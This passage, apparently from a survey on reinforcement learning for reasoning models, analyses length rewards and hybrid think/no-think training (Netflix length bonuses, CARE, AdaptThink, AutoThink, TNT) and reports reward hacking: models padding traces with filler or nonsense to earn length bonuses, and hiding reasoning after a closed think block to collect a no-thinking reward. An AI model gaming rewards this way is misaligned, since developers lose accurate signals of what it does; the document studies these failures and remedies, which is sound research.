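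A minimum length closes this loophole but can lead models to pad their reasoning, though they don't always do so. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded at least three lines of thinking, and the trained model wrote 6.1 lines on average on the GSM8K school maths problems. Correct responses averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5. Three lines were enough to earn the bonus, so the model probably wrote more because written working helps with such problems. *SAIL-RL* (2025) goes further and multiplies the score for the answer by a score for the reasoning, so a correct answer after an empty trace earns nothing for being correct.

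### Three length rewards at Netflix

Dong and colleagues rewarded length to try to reverse the collapse of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Netflix's yes-or-no judgements. Let $r$ be the usual reward of 1 or 0, $L$ the number of tokens and $L^*$ a target length.

Their first version added a bonus that kept growing with $L$, whether or not the answer was correct. The second deducted a penalty for every token short of the target:

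$$R = r + \lambda \min(0,\, L - L^*).$$

The third paid for length only if the answer was correct and the response was shorter than the target:

$$R = \begin{cases} r + \lambda L & \text{if } r = 1 \text{ and } L < L^*, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For this last version they set $L^* = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0002$, so the bonus can reach almost 0.2. The scores are macro-F1.

| Reward | Query Sensitivity | Tokens | Title quality | Tokens |
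|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Accuracy only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Bonus for all length | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for correct answers below the target | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

With the unconditional bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. If $\lambda$ was the same as in the third version, a response of that length earned a bonus of 1.64, more than the reward for a correct answer. The macro-F1 of 0.210 is worse than the score from always giving the more common label, which is at least 0.333. Many responses probably ended before giving a label.

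The target penalty stopped the runaway growth, and the model settled close to 1,000 tokens, but it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Its score of 0.760 is close to the 0.748 that the untrained model gets by answering directly, so the additional 800 or so tokens added almost nothing to its score.

Only the conditional bonus improved on the untrained model. Dong and colleagues argue that the first two versions failed because they rewarded length regardless of accuracy. This matters most on questions that the model always gets wrong. Suppose four wrong responses have 300 tokens and four have 980. Under the target penalty, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO turns that difference into advantages of −1 for the short responses and +1 for the long ones, so the model learns to write longer wrong responses. Under the conditional bonus, all eight get zero reward and the model learns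 nothing from them.

Comparisons in work on shortening responses also favour giving the length reward only to correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports better accuracy and shorter outputs with this restriction. Liu and colleagues found that it raised their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own algorithm, although more responses exceeded the length limit.

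### What the condition leaves open

The condition does much less to discourage filler on questions that the model usually gets right. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and pads its response from 300 to 980 tokens with text that doesn't affect the answer. The expected reward rises by 0.136 under the target penalty, from 0.76 to 0.90 (again assuming the same $\lambda$), and by 0.122 under the conditional bonus, from 0.95 to 1.08. The condition therefore reduces the gain from filler by only a tenth. Under either scheme, padding would still raise the expected reward slightly even if it lowered accuracy to 80%.

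The lengths in the table are a further reason for doubt. A correct response of 999 tokens earns 1.2 and one of 1,000 tokens earns 1, so the model has to stay just below the target to get the bonus. Its responses average 980 and 960 tokens. If a fifth of the queries had received 300-token traces, the rest would have had to average 1,150 tokens to bring the overall average to 980, and they would have lost the bonus. Easy and hard queries must therefore get traces of nearly the same length, which suggests that the length depends more on the reward than on the query.

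The improvement from 0.805 to 0.851 is real, but the reasoning trace may not have caused it. Dong and colleagues also tested a proprietary model without training it. It scored 0.901 on the same task when answering directly and 0.887 when reasoning first, so the task doesn't seem to require a long trace. Their comparison of rewards doesn't include the obvious control, a copy of Qwen trained to answer directly. They leave the faithfulness of the traces for future work.

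*Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a flat version of the conditional bonus for questions about videos and images. A correct response of 320 to 512 tokens earned an extra 0.2, regardless of its exact length. This removes the incentive to write up to the limit, but it still applies one range to all questions. According to *VL-Cogito* (2025), length rewards that didn't adapt to the question lengthened responses to easy image problems and led to lower accuracy than one that did. *ToolRL* (2025) rewarded longer think blocks in models that call software tools. The blocks grew, but performance didn't consistently improve, and smaller models may have got worse.

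### Letting accuracy set the direction

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined which questions show a link between response length and accuracy. They sampled 64 responses per question from three sizes of Qwen3 on two maths benchmarks. On questions that a model almost always or almost never solved, accuracy hardly varied with length. On questions it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer ones.

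They then trained the models with plain length rewards, which failed whether they favored longer or shorter traces. When they added $L/L_{\max}$ to the accuracy reward, where $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 6,144 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces grew almost to the limit and only about 35% of its responses still contained an answer. When they subtracted it, the same model's traces abruptly collapsed after about 35 steps and its answers became less accurate.

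Their remedy, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), decides separately for each question whether to reward or penalise length:

1. Sample 16 responses and sort them by length.
2. Compare the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight.
3. Set $d = +1$ if the longer half is more accurate, $d = -1$ if the shorter half is, and $d = 0$ if they tie.
4. Give each response the reward $y + d\,L/L_{\max}$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

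If three of the eight shorter responses and six of the eight longer ones are correct, then $d = +1$. A correct response receives 1.49 at 3,000 tokens and 1.16 at 1,000 tokens, while a wrong one receives 0.49 at 3,000 tokens. Because the length term never exceeds 1, a wrong response can't get a higher reward than a correct one to the same question. If all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong, both halves are equally accurate and length doesn't affect the reward. The model therefore has no incentive to pad its responses to easy questions once it reliably solves them, whereas Netflix's conditional bonus leaves that incentive in place.

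The estimate is noisy. If every response has a 50% chance of being correct regardless of its length, the halves tie 20% of the time, so CARE would assign a direction by chance to the other 80% of questions. These errors should roughly cancel over many questions. When He and colleagues recomputed the direction from eight of the 16 responses, it matched the full group's direction about 74% of the time on questions where the full group had favoured one.

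They compared CARE with accuracy-only GRPO on four maths benchmarks. The last column averages three repeated evaluations with different random seeds.

| Model | GRPO | CARE | CARE's gain in repeated evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens | +1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens | +0.6 points |

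The gains in accuracy are small, especially for the two larger models, but they come with shorter responses.

It is less clear that CARE would prevent a no-thinking collapse. Accuracy-only training already favours whichever length goes with correct answers to the same question, and CARE strengthens that tendency. If shorter attempts at audio questions or Netflix judgements are right slightly more often, CARE would shorten the traces faster. It also needs long responses to compare with short ones, so it can't do much for a model that has already stopped writing long ones. He and colleagues tested CARE only on mathematics, where the models started with long traces.

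### Questions the model can sometimes solve

Developers can also widen the accuracy gap by choosing which questions to train on. If a model always or never gets a question right, its accuracy is the same in both modes and the gap is zero. A low success rate also limits the gap. A model that thinks half the time and gets 5% of its attempts right can have a gap of at most 10 points, with 10% accuracy when thinking and 0% when answering directly. If it got 50% right, the gap could be as large as 100 points.

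StepFun targeted this middle range by selecting questions that the model solved in three to six of eight attempts. It repeated the selection before each round of reinforcement learning, using the previous round's model. The final set contained 3,000 audio questions and 2,000 text problems, mostly mathematics and code, where reasoning is more likely to help.

In a separate run, StepFun trained the model only on audio questions it had failed all eight times.

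| Training questions | Mean reward | Trace length by iteration 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 3 to 6 of 8 attempts | 0.75–0.80 | 2,300–2,800 tokens |
| Never solved in 8 attempts | 0.45–0.70, collapsing after iteration 50 | 1,800–2,000 tokens |

Traces started at 3,000 to 3,500 tokens in both runs. StepFun explains that many of the unsolved questions, such as which brand of car an engine sound belongs to, can't be answered from the audio. It argues that without successful attempts, nothing reinforces long reasoning.

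The rewards don't quite fit that explanation. If they include the 0.2 for a trace, as the formula does, a mean of 0.45 to 0.70 corresponds to 31% to 63% correct answers, so the model was often right on questions it had previously failed eight times in a row. It may have guessed or memorised the answers, and neither requires a long trace. If so, reasoning would have added little accuracy even where the model succeeded. StepFun also tried 200,000 audio questions without filtering by difficulty and saw no improvement.

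A mid-range success rate makes a large gap possible but doesn't guarantee one, since an audio question may be hard because the sound is hard to hear. A more direct filter would compare attempts with and without thinking and keep the questions where thinking improves accuracy.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close to this. After finding that models exploit rewards for longer responses, it trained only on questions where correct responses were longer on average than wrong ones. This can teach a model to write longer solutions without rewarding length directly, but it discards most of the sampled responses. Also, even if length had no effect on accuracy, about half the questions would pass the filter by chance, and each would bias the model towards longer responses.

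### Reasoning about the sound itself

The accuracy gap also depends on how good the reasoning is. StepFun found that audio models often reason about a transcript or caption instead of the sound. Asked why a song is sad, such a model might cite lyrics that mention sadness and overlook the minor key and falling melody. Longer reasoning of this kind can't recover what the transcript leaves out, and it may make the model abandon a correct first answer.

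StepFun repeatedly trains the model on selected examples of its own reasoning. In each round, it picks questions that depend on features such as pitch, rhythm or timbre and samples several responses to each. It keeps the responses that refer to the sound, are coherently reasoned and, where the answer can be checked, are correct. It then fine-tunes the model on these responses and on text reasoning, applies reinforcement learning and starts the next round with the improved model. Unlike a bonus for length, this can raise accuracy in thinking mode, so an accuracy-only reward would then favour thinking more than before.

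StepFun doesn't test the method separately from the rest of the training, and the final scores give mixed support. Step-Audio-R1 scored 11.6 points higher than Step-Audio 2 on MMSU, which tests spoken-language understanding, including cues such as emotion and intonation. But it did no better on MMAU, and its largest gain was on Big Bench Audio, whose logic questions a model could mostly answer from a transcript.

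According to the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), prolonged training on checkable answers had made audio models' replies terse and mechanical. StepFun therefore trained Step-Audio-R1.5 with an additional reward model that compares the whole reply with a reference reply, taking the preceding conversation into account. In StepFun's tests, the score on a benchmark of multi-turn spoken dialogue rose from 24.6% to 41.2%, while the MMAU score rose by less than a point. Reasoning can improve a whole reply in more ways than it can improve a single label, so this reward might also increase the advantage of thinking over answering directly, but the reported scores don't compare the two modes.

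## Training methods that keep both modes in use

A hybrid model should think about hard questions and answer easy ones directly. To learn which are which, it has to keep producing both kinds of response to the same question, because GRPO can only compare the modes when both appear in a group. Researchers have tried to ensure this by changing the mode token's credit, the sampling or the rewards. Most of them wanted models that take less compute to run as well as stable training, so nearly all their methods also reward short answers.

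### Separate credit for the mode token

In DeGRPO, the remedy that Fang and colleagues used against their model's collapse, response $i$ contributes

$$\alpha A_i\,g_{i,0} \;+\; \frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} g_{i,t}$$

to the update (leaving out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model), where $T_i$ is the number of tokens after the mode token and $\alpha = 1/1000$.

After fine-tuning, the model's MATH-500 responses averaged 989 tokens in the short mode and 6,209 in the thinking mode, so plain GRPO would weight the two mode tokens at roughly 1/990 and 1/6,210. DeGRPO leaves the short-mode token's weight almost unchanged and makes the thinking-mode token's weight about six times as large.

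With equal weights, the share of short responses fell at first, then rose again once training had improved the short answers. By the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used thinking mode on every AIME problem but on few school-level ones.

| Benchmark | Questions with thinking | Accuracy, original → trained | Mean tokens, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 |
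| MATH-500 | 52% | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 95.8% → 94.6% | 3,029 → 1,144 |
| GSM8K | 13% | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 |

The first row shows that choosing a mode accounts for only part of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, the model never skipped thinking but still used 61% fewer tokens because its traces had become shorter. The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 also has more than one cause, since the initial fine-tuning had already lowered accuracy in thinking mode to 83.6%.

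At $\alpha = 0.5$, the model settled sooner on which mode to use, and Fang and colleagues warn that it could switch to thinking too early, as Xu and colleagues saw with large weights. Its choice of mode would then reflect its initial accuracy instead of what it could learn to do.

AdaThinking-E separates the mode token more completely. Its tokens after the mode token learn from correctness and format, as in GRPO, while the mode token has its own reward, based on how undecided the model is. If $p$ is the probability of thinking, the entropy of the choice is

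$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when the model is evenly split, 0.47 at $p = 0.9$ and 0 when it is certain. The reward for a mode token of type $m$ is

$$E_m = w_m\big[(1-s)H + s(1-H)\big],$$

plus a term that keeps the model from starting with anything other than a mode token. The schedule $s$, which shifts the reward from indecision to decisiveness, rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.02 at the start of training to 0.5 after 40% of the steps and almost 1 at the end.

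The weight $w_m$ links the choice of mode to accuracy. It starts from the ratio of the two modes' accuracies among 16 responses to the same question. If thinking is right 80% of the time and answering directly 40%, thinking gets a weight of 2 and answering directly gets 0.5. The first correction to this ratio supports the model's existing preference when both modes are accurate but one has few samples, so that a single lucky direct answer can't change the choice. The second sorts accuracies into low, medium and high, with boundaries at 30% and 70% in the final version. It favours thinking when both modes are low, and answering directly when both are medium or both are high.

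Wang and colleagues present the method as free of human judgements about when to think, but that last rule builds in a preference for brevity. Accuracies of 65% with thinking and 35% without fall into the same tier, so the correction favours the direct answer even though thinking is 30 points more accurate. Without the two corrections, the model used thinking on 40% of ChartQA questions and 83% of OCR-Reasoning questions. With them, it used thinking on 24% and 62% and was about one point more accurate on both.

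The entropy part may work differently from how it looks. Entropy depends on the model's probabilities before it samples anything, so it is the same for every response to a question. If training treats $E_m$ like an ordinary reward, the expected push towards thinking is

$$p(1-p)\,(w_T - w_N)\big[(1-s)H + s(1-H)\big].$$

The accuracy weights then determine the direction of the updates, and the entropy affects only their size. Early in training, the updates shrink as the model becomes confident, which gives the weaker mode time to improve. Late in training, confidence no longer shrinks them in this way. This would also explain why rewarding confidence from the first step left the model using only the no-thinking mode.

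When the trained 7-billion-parameter model could choose whether to think, it scored at least as well on all eight document benchmarks as when it was forced into either mode. The comparison is more informative for a second version, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, because thinking makes a bigger difference to its scores. On OCR-Reasoning, it scored 31.2% when forced to answer directly, 49.4% when forced to think and 49.7% when it could choose. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, R-4B, another hybrid model for images, scored 56.8% while thinking on 82% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter AdaThinking-E model scored 56.7% while thinking on 27%.

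### Making the model sample both modes

Assigning credit to the mode token more accurately doesn't help if the model never samples one of the modes, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 almost never skips thinking by closing its think block immediately. When *AdaptThink* compared its method with plain GRPO, the GRPO model kept thinking on every problem. Its MATH500 responses shortened to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again.

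AdaptThink instead generates half of the training responses to each question in thinking mode and half in no-thinking mode. It forces the first token to be either a common opening word such as "Alright" or the closing tag, and the model writes the rest. Importance sampling corrects the loss for the difference between these forced odds and the model's own. Both modes therefore stay in the training data even if the model rarely chooses one of them itself.

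The objective begins as a constrained problem: maximise the share of direct answers without letting accuracy fall below the original model's. Turning the constraint into a penalty gives each response $y$ to question $x$ the advantage

$$A(x,y) = \delta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{no thinking}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's accuracy on that question, estimated from 16 responses before training. Answering directly has the higher average advantage when $q_N + \delta > q_T$. With the default $\delta = 0.05$, the model should therefore stop thinking on questions where thinking raises accuracy by less than five percentage points.

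After training on 40,000 maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave responses that were 53% shorter on average across GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Both results are relative to the models before reinforcement learning, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the additional training on maths.

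A direct answer earns the bonus $\delta$ even when it is wrong. On a question that neither mode can solve, $\delta$ is therefore the only difference in reward between them, and the model learns to answer without thinking. This may be why the smaller model skipped thinking on 40% of AIME problems, while the larger one, which solves many more of them, skipped it on 6%.

Kassenaar and colleagues combined forced sampling with two other safeguards after their Countdown runs collapsed. Their new router chooses between NoThink, Short and Long with its first token. For the first 45 of 90 steps, training forces two of the eight responses to each question into each mode and leaves the other two free. A response without a mode token scores −0.5, which lowers the group's average and raises the advantage of every forced response. If both free responses lack a mode token and all six forced responses are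 wrong and score 0, each forced response still gets an advantage of +0.125, so the model learns to write mode tokens even on questions it can't solve.

Token limits enforce the difference between the modes. A NoThink answer must finish within 1,024 tokens and a Short one within 3,000, or it counts as wrong. Long is limited only by the 16,384-token context. The labels therefore can't lose their meaning as they did on Countdown. If the model chooses Short for a problem that needs 5,000 tokens, it loses the reward, so the accuracy gap between modes reappears on hard questions.

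Correct brief answers also start with a higher reward. A correct NoThink response starts at 1.3 and a correct Short one at 1.2, and both rewards fall with every token, while a correct Long response always gets 1. NoThink has the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and Short has the highest from there to about 3,000.

The last safeguard is a balance term. After subtracting the group's average reward, Kassenaar and colleagues add

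$$\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f_m\right)$$

to the advantage of a response in mode $m$, where $f_m$ is that mode's share of the freely sampled responses and $\beta = 1$. Because it comes after the subtraction, the average can't cancel it. A positive correction applies only to correct responses and a negative one only to wrong responses, with an exception for wrong Long responses, which are never penalised. This makes the protection lopsided. If every response uses NoThink, each wrong one loses an extra 0.67. If every response uses Long, the term does nothing, so it guards against losing thinking much more than against thinking too much.

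All three modes were still in use at step 90, at shares of about 20%, 32% and 47%. The table averages three training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and includes copies that had to use one mode throughout.

| Model | MATH-500 | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 4,743 | 83.1% | 1,930 |
| Always NoThink | 66.8% | 1,096 | 75.7% | 336 |
| Always Short | 72.7% | 2,030 | 75.6% | 440 |
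| Always Long | 80.2% | 4,507 | 83.7% | 1,665 |
| Free choice | 78.2% | 2,810 | 78.1% | 459 |

On MATH-500, the router used 41% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 1.4 points lower. On GSM8K it lost 5 points, although the paper describes the router as within one to two points of the original. The router learned when to use each mode on competition maths, and it apparently sent too many school problems to NoThink. The always-Long copy is a fairer comparison for accuracy because it had the same training. It scored higher than the router on both benchmarks, so the router's only advantage over it is using fewer tokens.

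Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model both modes before reinforcement learning begins. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, ARM, an adaptive model from 2025, learns four formats this way: direct answers, short reasoning, long reasoning and code. Gan and colleagues group KAT-V1, another hybrid model, with models whose fine-tuning data pair easy questions with direct answers and hard ones with thinking. From such data a model learns which mode to use, but someone first has to sort the questions by difficulty and produce good responses in both modes.

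### Rewards that change with the mix

AutoThink starts with a small prompt change instead of forced sampling or fine-tuning. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Learning When to Think*, found that adding an ellipsis after the opening think tag makes models distilled from R1 skip thinking some of the time. The models skip at random, regardless of difficulty, but they produce responses in both modes for reinforcement learning to compare.

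The basic reward for an answer after thinking is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a direct answer, the rewards are 2 and −1. If $q_T$ is the model's accuracy with thinking and $q_N$ its accuracy without, thinking earns $q_T$ on average and answering directly earns $3q_N - 1$. When both modes are equally accurate, this favours direct answers above 50% accuracy and thinking below it. The reward thus builds in the desired behaviour of answering easy questions directly and hard ones after thinking.

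It still collapsed, this time into always thinking. The average accuracies of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model may explain this. Over five maths benchmarks, it scored 48.6% with a normal prompt and 37.5% with a prompt that suppresses thinking. At those accuracies, the average reward would be 0.486 for thinking and 0.125 for answering directly. On the MATH benchmark alone, where the scores were 83.1% and 70.4%, it would be 0.83 for thinking and 1.11 for answering directly. A model that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones favours the mode with the higher average reward, so it may stop answering directly before it learns which questions it can answer correctly without thinking.

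Tu and colleagues also tried adding a small length term from the start to favour shorter correct responses, and the model collapsed into never thinking. The term takes only about 0.1 off the reward for a correct response two standard deviations longer than average, so a small change in reward could determine which of the two collapses occurred.

Their remedy makes a mode less rewarding as it becomes more common. If a share $z$ of a training batch thinks, every thinking response loses

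$$\delta = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 2(z - 0.5))\big)$$

on average. (A correct one then earns $1-\delta$ and a wrong one $-\delta$.) A similar rule applies to direct answers when they exceed half of the batch. With the benchmark averages above, thinking and answering directly earn the same when $0.486 - 2(z - 0.5) = 0.125$, at a thinking share of 68%. Below that share thinking earns more and above it less, so the mixture becomes stable.

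Like any mode bonus, $\delta$ has no effect in a group where every response uses thinking, so the rule depends on the ellipsis to keep both modes present in each group.

AutoThink uses the balanced reward only in its first stage. The second stage switches to the basic reward with a higher token limit, and the third adds the length term.

| Stage | Token limit in training | Average accuracy | Mean tokens |
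|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| 1. Balanced modes | 8,000 | 45.6% | 6,465 |
| 2. Basic reward | 16,000 | 51.4% | 7,295 |
| 3. Length term | 24,000 | 51.7% | 5,108 |

The basic reward caused a collapse when used from the start, but not in the second stage, after the model had practised both modes. Skipping the second stage gave an accuracy of only 47.6%. The length term isn't always worthwhile, though. On DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, the third stage lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%, below the model's original 56.7%.

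Another way to delay the pressure for brevity is to tie it to accuracy. In *Think in Blocks*, Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025) train a model to output the number of reasoning blocks it will write, from zero upwards. The reward includes a bonus for zero blocks and penalties for the number and length of blocks. It multiplies the bonus and penalties by a factor that is 0 while accuracy is below a lower threshold and rises to 1 at an upper one. Below the lower threshold, the model therefore trains on correctness alone.

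### Protecting correct reasoning from the bonus

A brevity bonus can make GRPO penalize correct answers. When all responses to a question are correct, the long ones score below the group's average, so GRPO makes every token in their reasoning less likely, even though the reasoning is sound.

Xu and colleagues avoid this in *Stable Adaptive Thinking* by adding the bonus $\delta$ after the subtraction. In an all-correct group, long responses then get an advantage of 0 and short ones get $\delta$. A correct long response can never get a negative advantage. This protects how the model reasons more than how often it reasons. The probabilities of the two mode tokens must add up to 1, so making the short token more likely makes thinking less likely, even without a penalty on long responses.

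Length-aware gradient regulation weights each token in a response of length $L$ by $1/L^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a token in a 400-token response gets ten times the weight of one in a 4,000-token response, but at the paper's preferred $\beta = 0.4$, it gets only about 2.5 times the weight.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on about 600,000 thinking and 600,000 direct responses. They then ran AdaptThink and Thinkless from the same fine-tuned models, so different starting models can't explain differences between the two methods' results. The changes below are relative to a copy of the model that always thinks, averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

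| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Adaptive Thinking | +3.7 points | −40.6% | +3.6 points | −43.9% |
| AdaptThink | +0.9 points | −38.3% | 0.0 points | −39.9% |
| Thinkless | −1.5 points | −32.6% | −0.5 points | −41.6% |

All three methods kept both modes in use, in proportions that were similar across methods. The smaller models, for example, answered 69% to 71% of MATH-500 questions directly but at most about 5% of AIME questions. The differences in accuracy must therefore come mostly from how well the models reason within each mode or which questions they use it for.

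### Thinking under the no-thinking label

A reward for the no-thinking label can encourage a model to think after its think block has closed, as happened with AutoThink. Gan and colleagues show one response that begins with the closing tag, so it is classed as direct. The response then reasons at length, with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", before writing a second closing tag and giving the correct answer.

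Under AutoThink's reward, a model that hides its thinking keeps the accuracy $q_T$ but is rewarded as if it had answered directly. Its expected reward is then $3q_T - 1$ instead of $q_T$, which is higher whenever thinking is right more than half the time. At AutoThink's starting accuracy of 83.1% on MATH, hiding the reasoning would raise the expected reward from 0.83 to 1.49. Under AdaptThink's reward, hiding the reasoning always adds $\delta$.

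Tu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and one of their tests shows its extent. Using a prompt that closes the think block in advance made little difference to the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, it scored 32.7% with 8,668 tokens under this prompt, compared with 34.6% and 9,514 tokens when it could choose whether to think. Before training, a similar prompt had cut accuracy from 27.5% to 15.8%.

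A single token limit for direct answers, the obvious defence, suits few questions. A worked solution to an olympiad problem may be longer than a full thinking trace for a simple sum, so a limit that allows the solution also leaves room for the trace in a direct answer to the sum.

Gan and colleagues' method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), sets a limit for each question:

1. Sample several responses and separate those that think from those that don't.
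2. In the thinking responses, count the tokens after the closing tag, where only the finished solution should be.
3. Take the average and double it. This is the limit for direct answers to that question, or 1,000 tokens if no response used thinking.
4. Give a direct answer within the limit 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and any longer one −2. Thinking responses earn 1 or 0.

If the solutions after thinking average 400 tokens, a direct answer can use up to 800. A correct 3,000-token answer labeled as no-thinking then scores worse than a short wrong one.

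A model could in principle loosen the limit by writing longer solutions after thinking, since the reward doesn't discourage this. The trained model's direct answers averaged only 837 tokens, so this doesn't seem to have happened. Gan and colleagues also used five sets of maths problems to compare released models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Direct answers on AMC 2023 | Tokens per direct answer |
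|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 12,736 | 0% | – |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 5% | 402 |
| AdaptThink, $\delta = 0$ | 39.6% | 7,356 | 28% | 3,246 |
| AdaptThink, $\delta = 0.05$ | 36.1% | 5,104 | 72% | 2,281 |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 40.0% | 6,352 | 48% | 2,570 |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 29% | 837 |

Thinkless has the shortest direct answers even without a limit, probably because its fine-tuning fixed the style of each mode beforehand. The fine-tuning used about two million examples, 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning. For TNT, words that signal thinking appeared in fewer than 10% of the direct answers on every benchmark.

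TNT cut token use by 54%, mostly by shortening its thinking traces, as Thinkless did on AIME. TNT's thinking responses averaged 6,736 tokens, about half the original model's average, and it answered directly on only 1% to 29% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

### What happens without a brevity bonus

The safeguards partly answer a pressure that the rewards themselves create.

| Method | What it pays for | Model sizes | Training questions |
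|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless | Correct short answers earn more | 1.5B | Maths |
| AdaptThink | Every direct answer earns $\delta$ | 1.5B, 7B | Maths |
| Three-mode router | Correct brief answers earn more until step 60 | 1.5B | Maths |
| AutoThink | Correct direct answers earn double | 1.5B, 7B | Maths |
| Stable Adaptive Thinking | Correct short answers get a larger advantage | 1.5B, 7B | Maths |
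| TNT | Correct direct answers earn double | 1.5B, 7B | Maths |
| AdaThinking-E | Direct mode favoured when both modes are in the same medium or high tier | 7B, 8B | Document images |

AdaptThink offers the best test of balanced sampling alone because it includes a run with $\delta = 0$, in which the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

| $\delta$ | GSM8K accuracy | Direct answers | MATH500 accuracy | Direct answers | AIME 2024 accuracy | Direct answers |
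|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 70% | 86.0% | 50% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 83.1% | 76% | 83.4% | 63% | 31.3% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 83.1% | 87% | 82.0% | 77% | 31.0% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 92% | 78.2% | 90% | 26.7% | 84% |

Without a bonus for brevity, the model still learned to answer most school problems directly and to think on nearly every AIME problem. It was also more accurate than every version trained with a bonus, and it used 33% fewer tokens than the original model. The accuracy-only reward was enough to teach the model when to think, once it saw both modes on each question. Adding a bonus saved more tokens, but a bonus of 0.1 nearly eliminated thinking on problems that needed it.

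Here too, answers labeled direct may contain reasoning. In Gan and colleagues' tests, the $\delta = 0$ model's direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 5,468 tokens. This model got no bonus for putting its reasoning outside the think block, but accuracy alone can reward reasoning wherever the model writes it, as in the Qwen3 runs with an empty think block in every prompt.

Kassenaar and colleagues ran a shorter test of the same kind. From step 60, every correct answer earned a reward of 1 in all three modes, and the balance term faded to zero by step 85. The mixture of modes was still present at step 90, but five steps without the balance term are too few to show that it would last.

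Some evidence suggests that the learned choice carries over to other subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the default AdaptThink model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 16% of questions directly and scored 42.2%, up from 35.7%. Xu and colleagues' model scored 50.4% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 47.5% for a copy that always thinks. Both models had trained on maths, where thinking clearly helps on the harder problems. Nobody has tried these methods on the audio questions or Netflix judgements that made other models stop reasoning. If thinking doesn't increase the reward on those tasks, sampling both modes equally would only help the model learn that sooner.

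## Reasoning that stays on the page but stops mattering

A model that always writes a reasoning trace may still reach its answer without using it. Many prompts ask for reasoning and many format rewards encourage it, so the model keeps writing traces during training. But if the model can answer correctly without using the trace, an accuracy-only reward provides no incentive to make the trace useful. Unused reasoning is harder to detect than an empty trace because format checks still pass and token counts may not fall.

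### Credit for tokens that did nothing

The usual explanation is that GRPO reinforces every token of a successful response, including tokens that contributed nothing. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* about models that find objects in photographs. A user describes a need, such as something to hold soapy water, and the model writes a reasoning trace and then draws a box around a suitable object. The reward is the intersection over union (IoU) of this box and the correct one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct object is a bucket, the model earns the same reward for a given box around it whether its reasoning led to the bucket or to a sponge.

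However, wrong responses spread blame as widely as correct ones spread credit. In the earlier group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0, the six correct responses get +0.577 each and the two wrong ones get −1.732 each. If three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones contain an irrelevant trace, those traces receive $3 \times 0.577 - 1.732 \approx 0$ in total. If the trace has no effect on the answer, irrelevant traces are on average equally common among correct and wrong responses, so credit and blame cancel. Uniform credit therefore doesn't steadily push a model towards irrelevant reasoning. The content of an ignored trace depends on other influences, such as chance, length normalisation, a format reward or the penalty for moving away from the original model.

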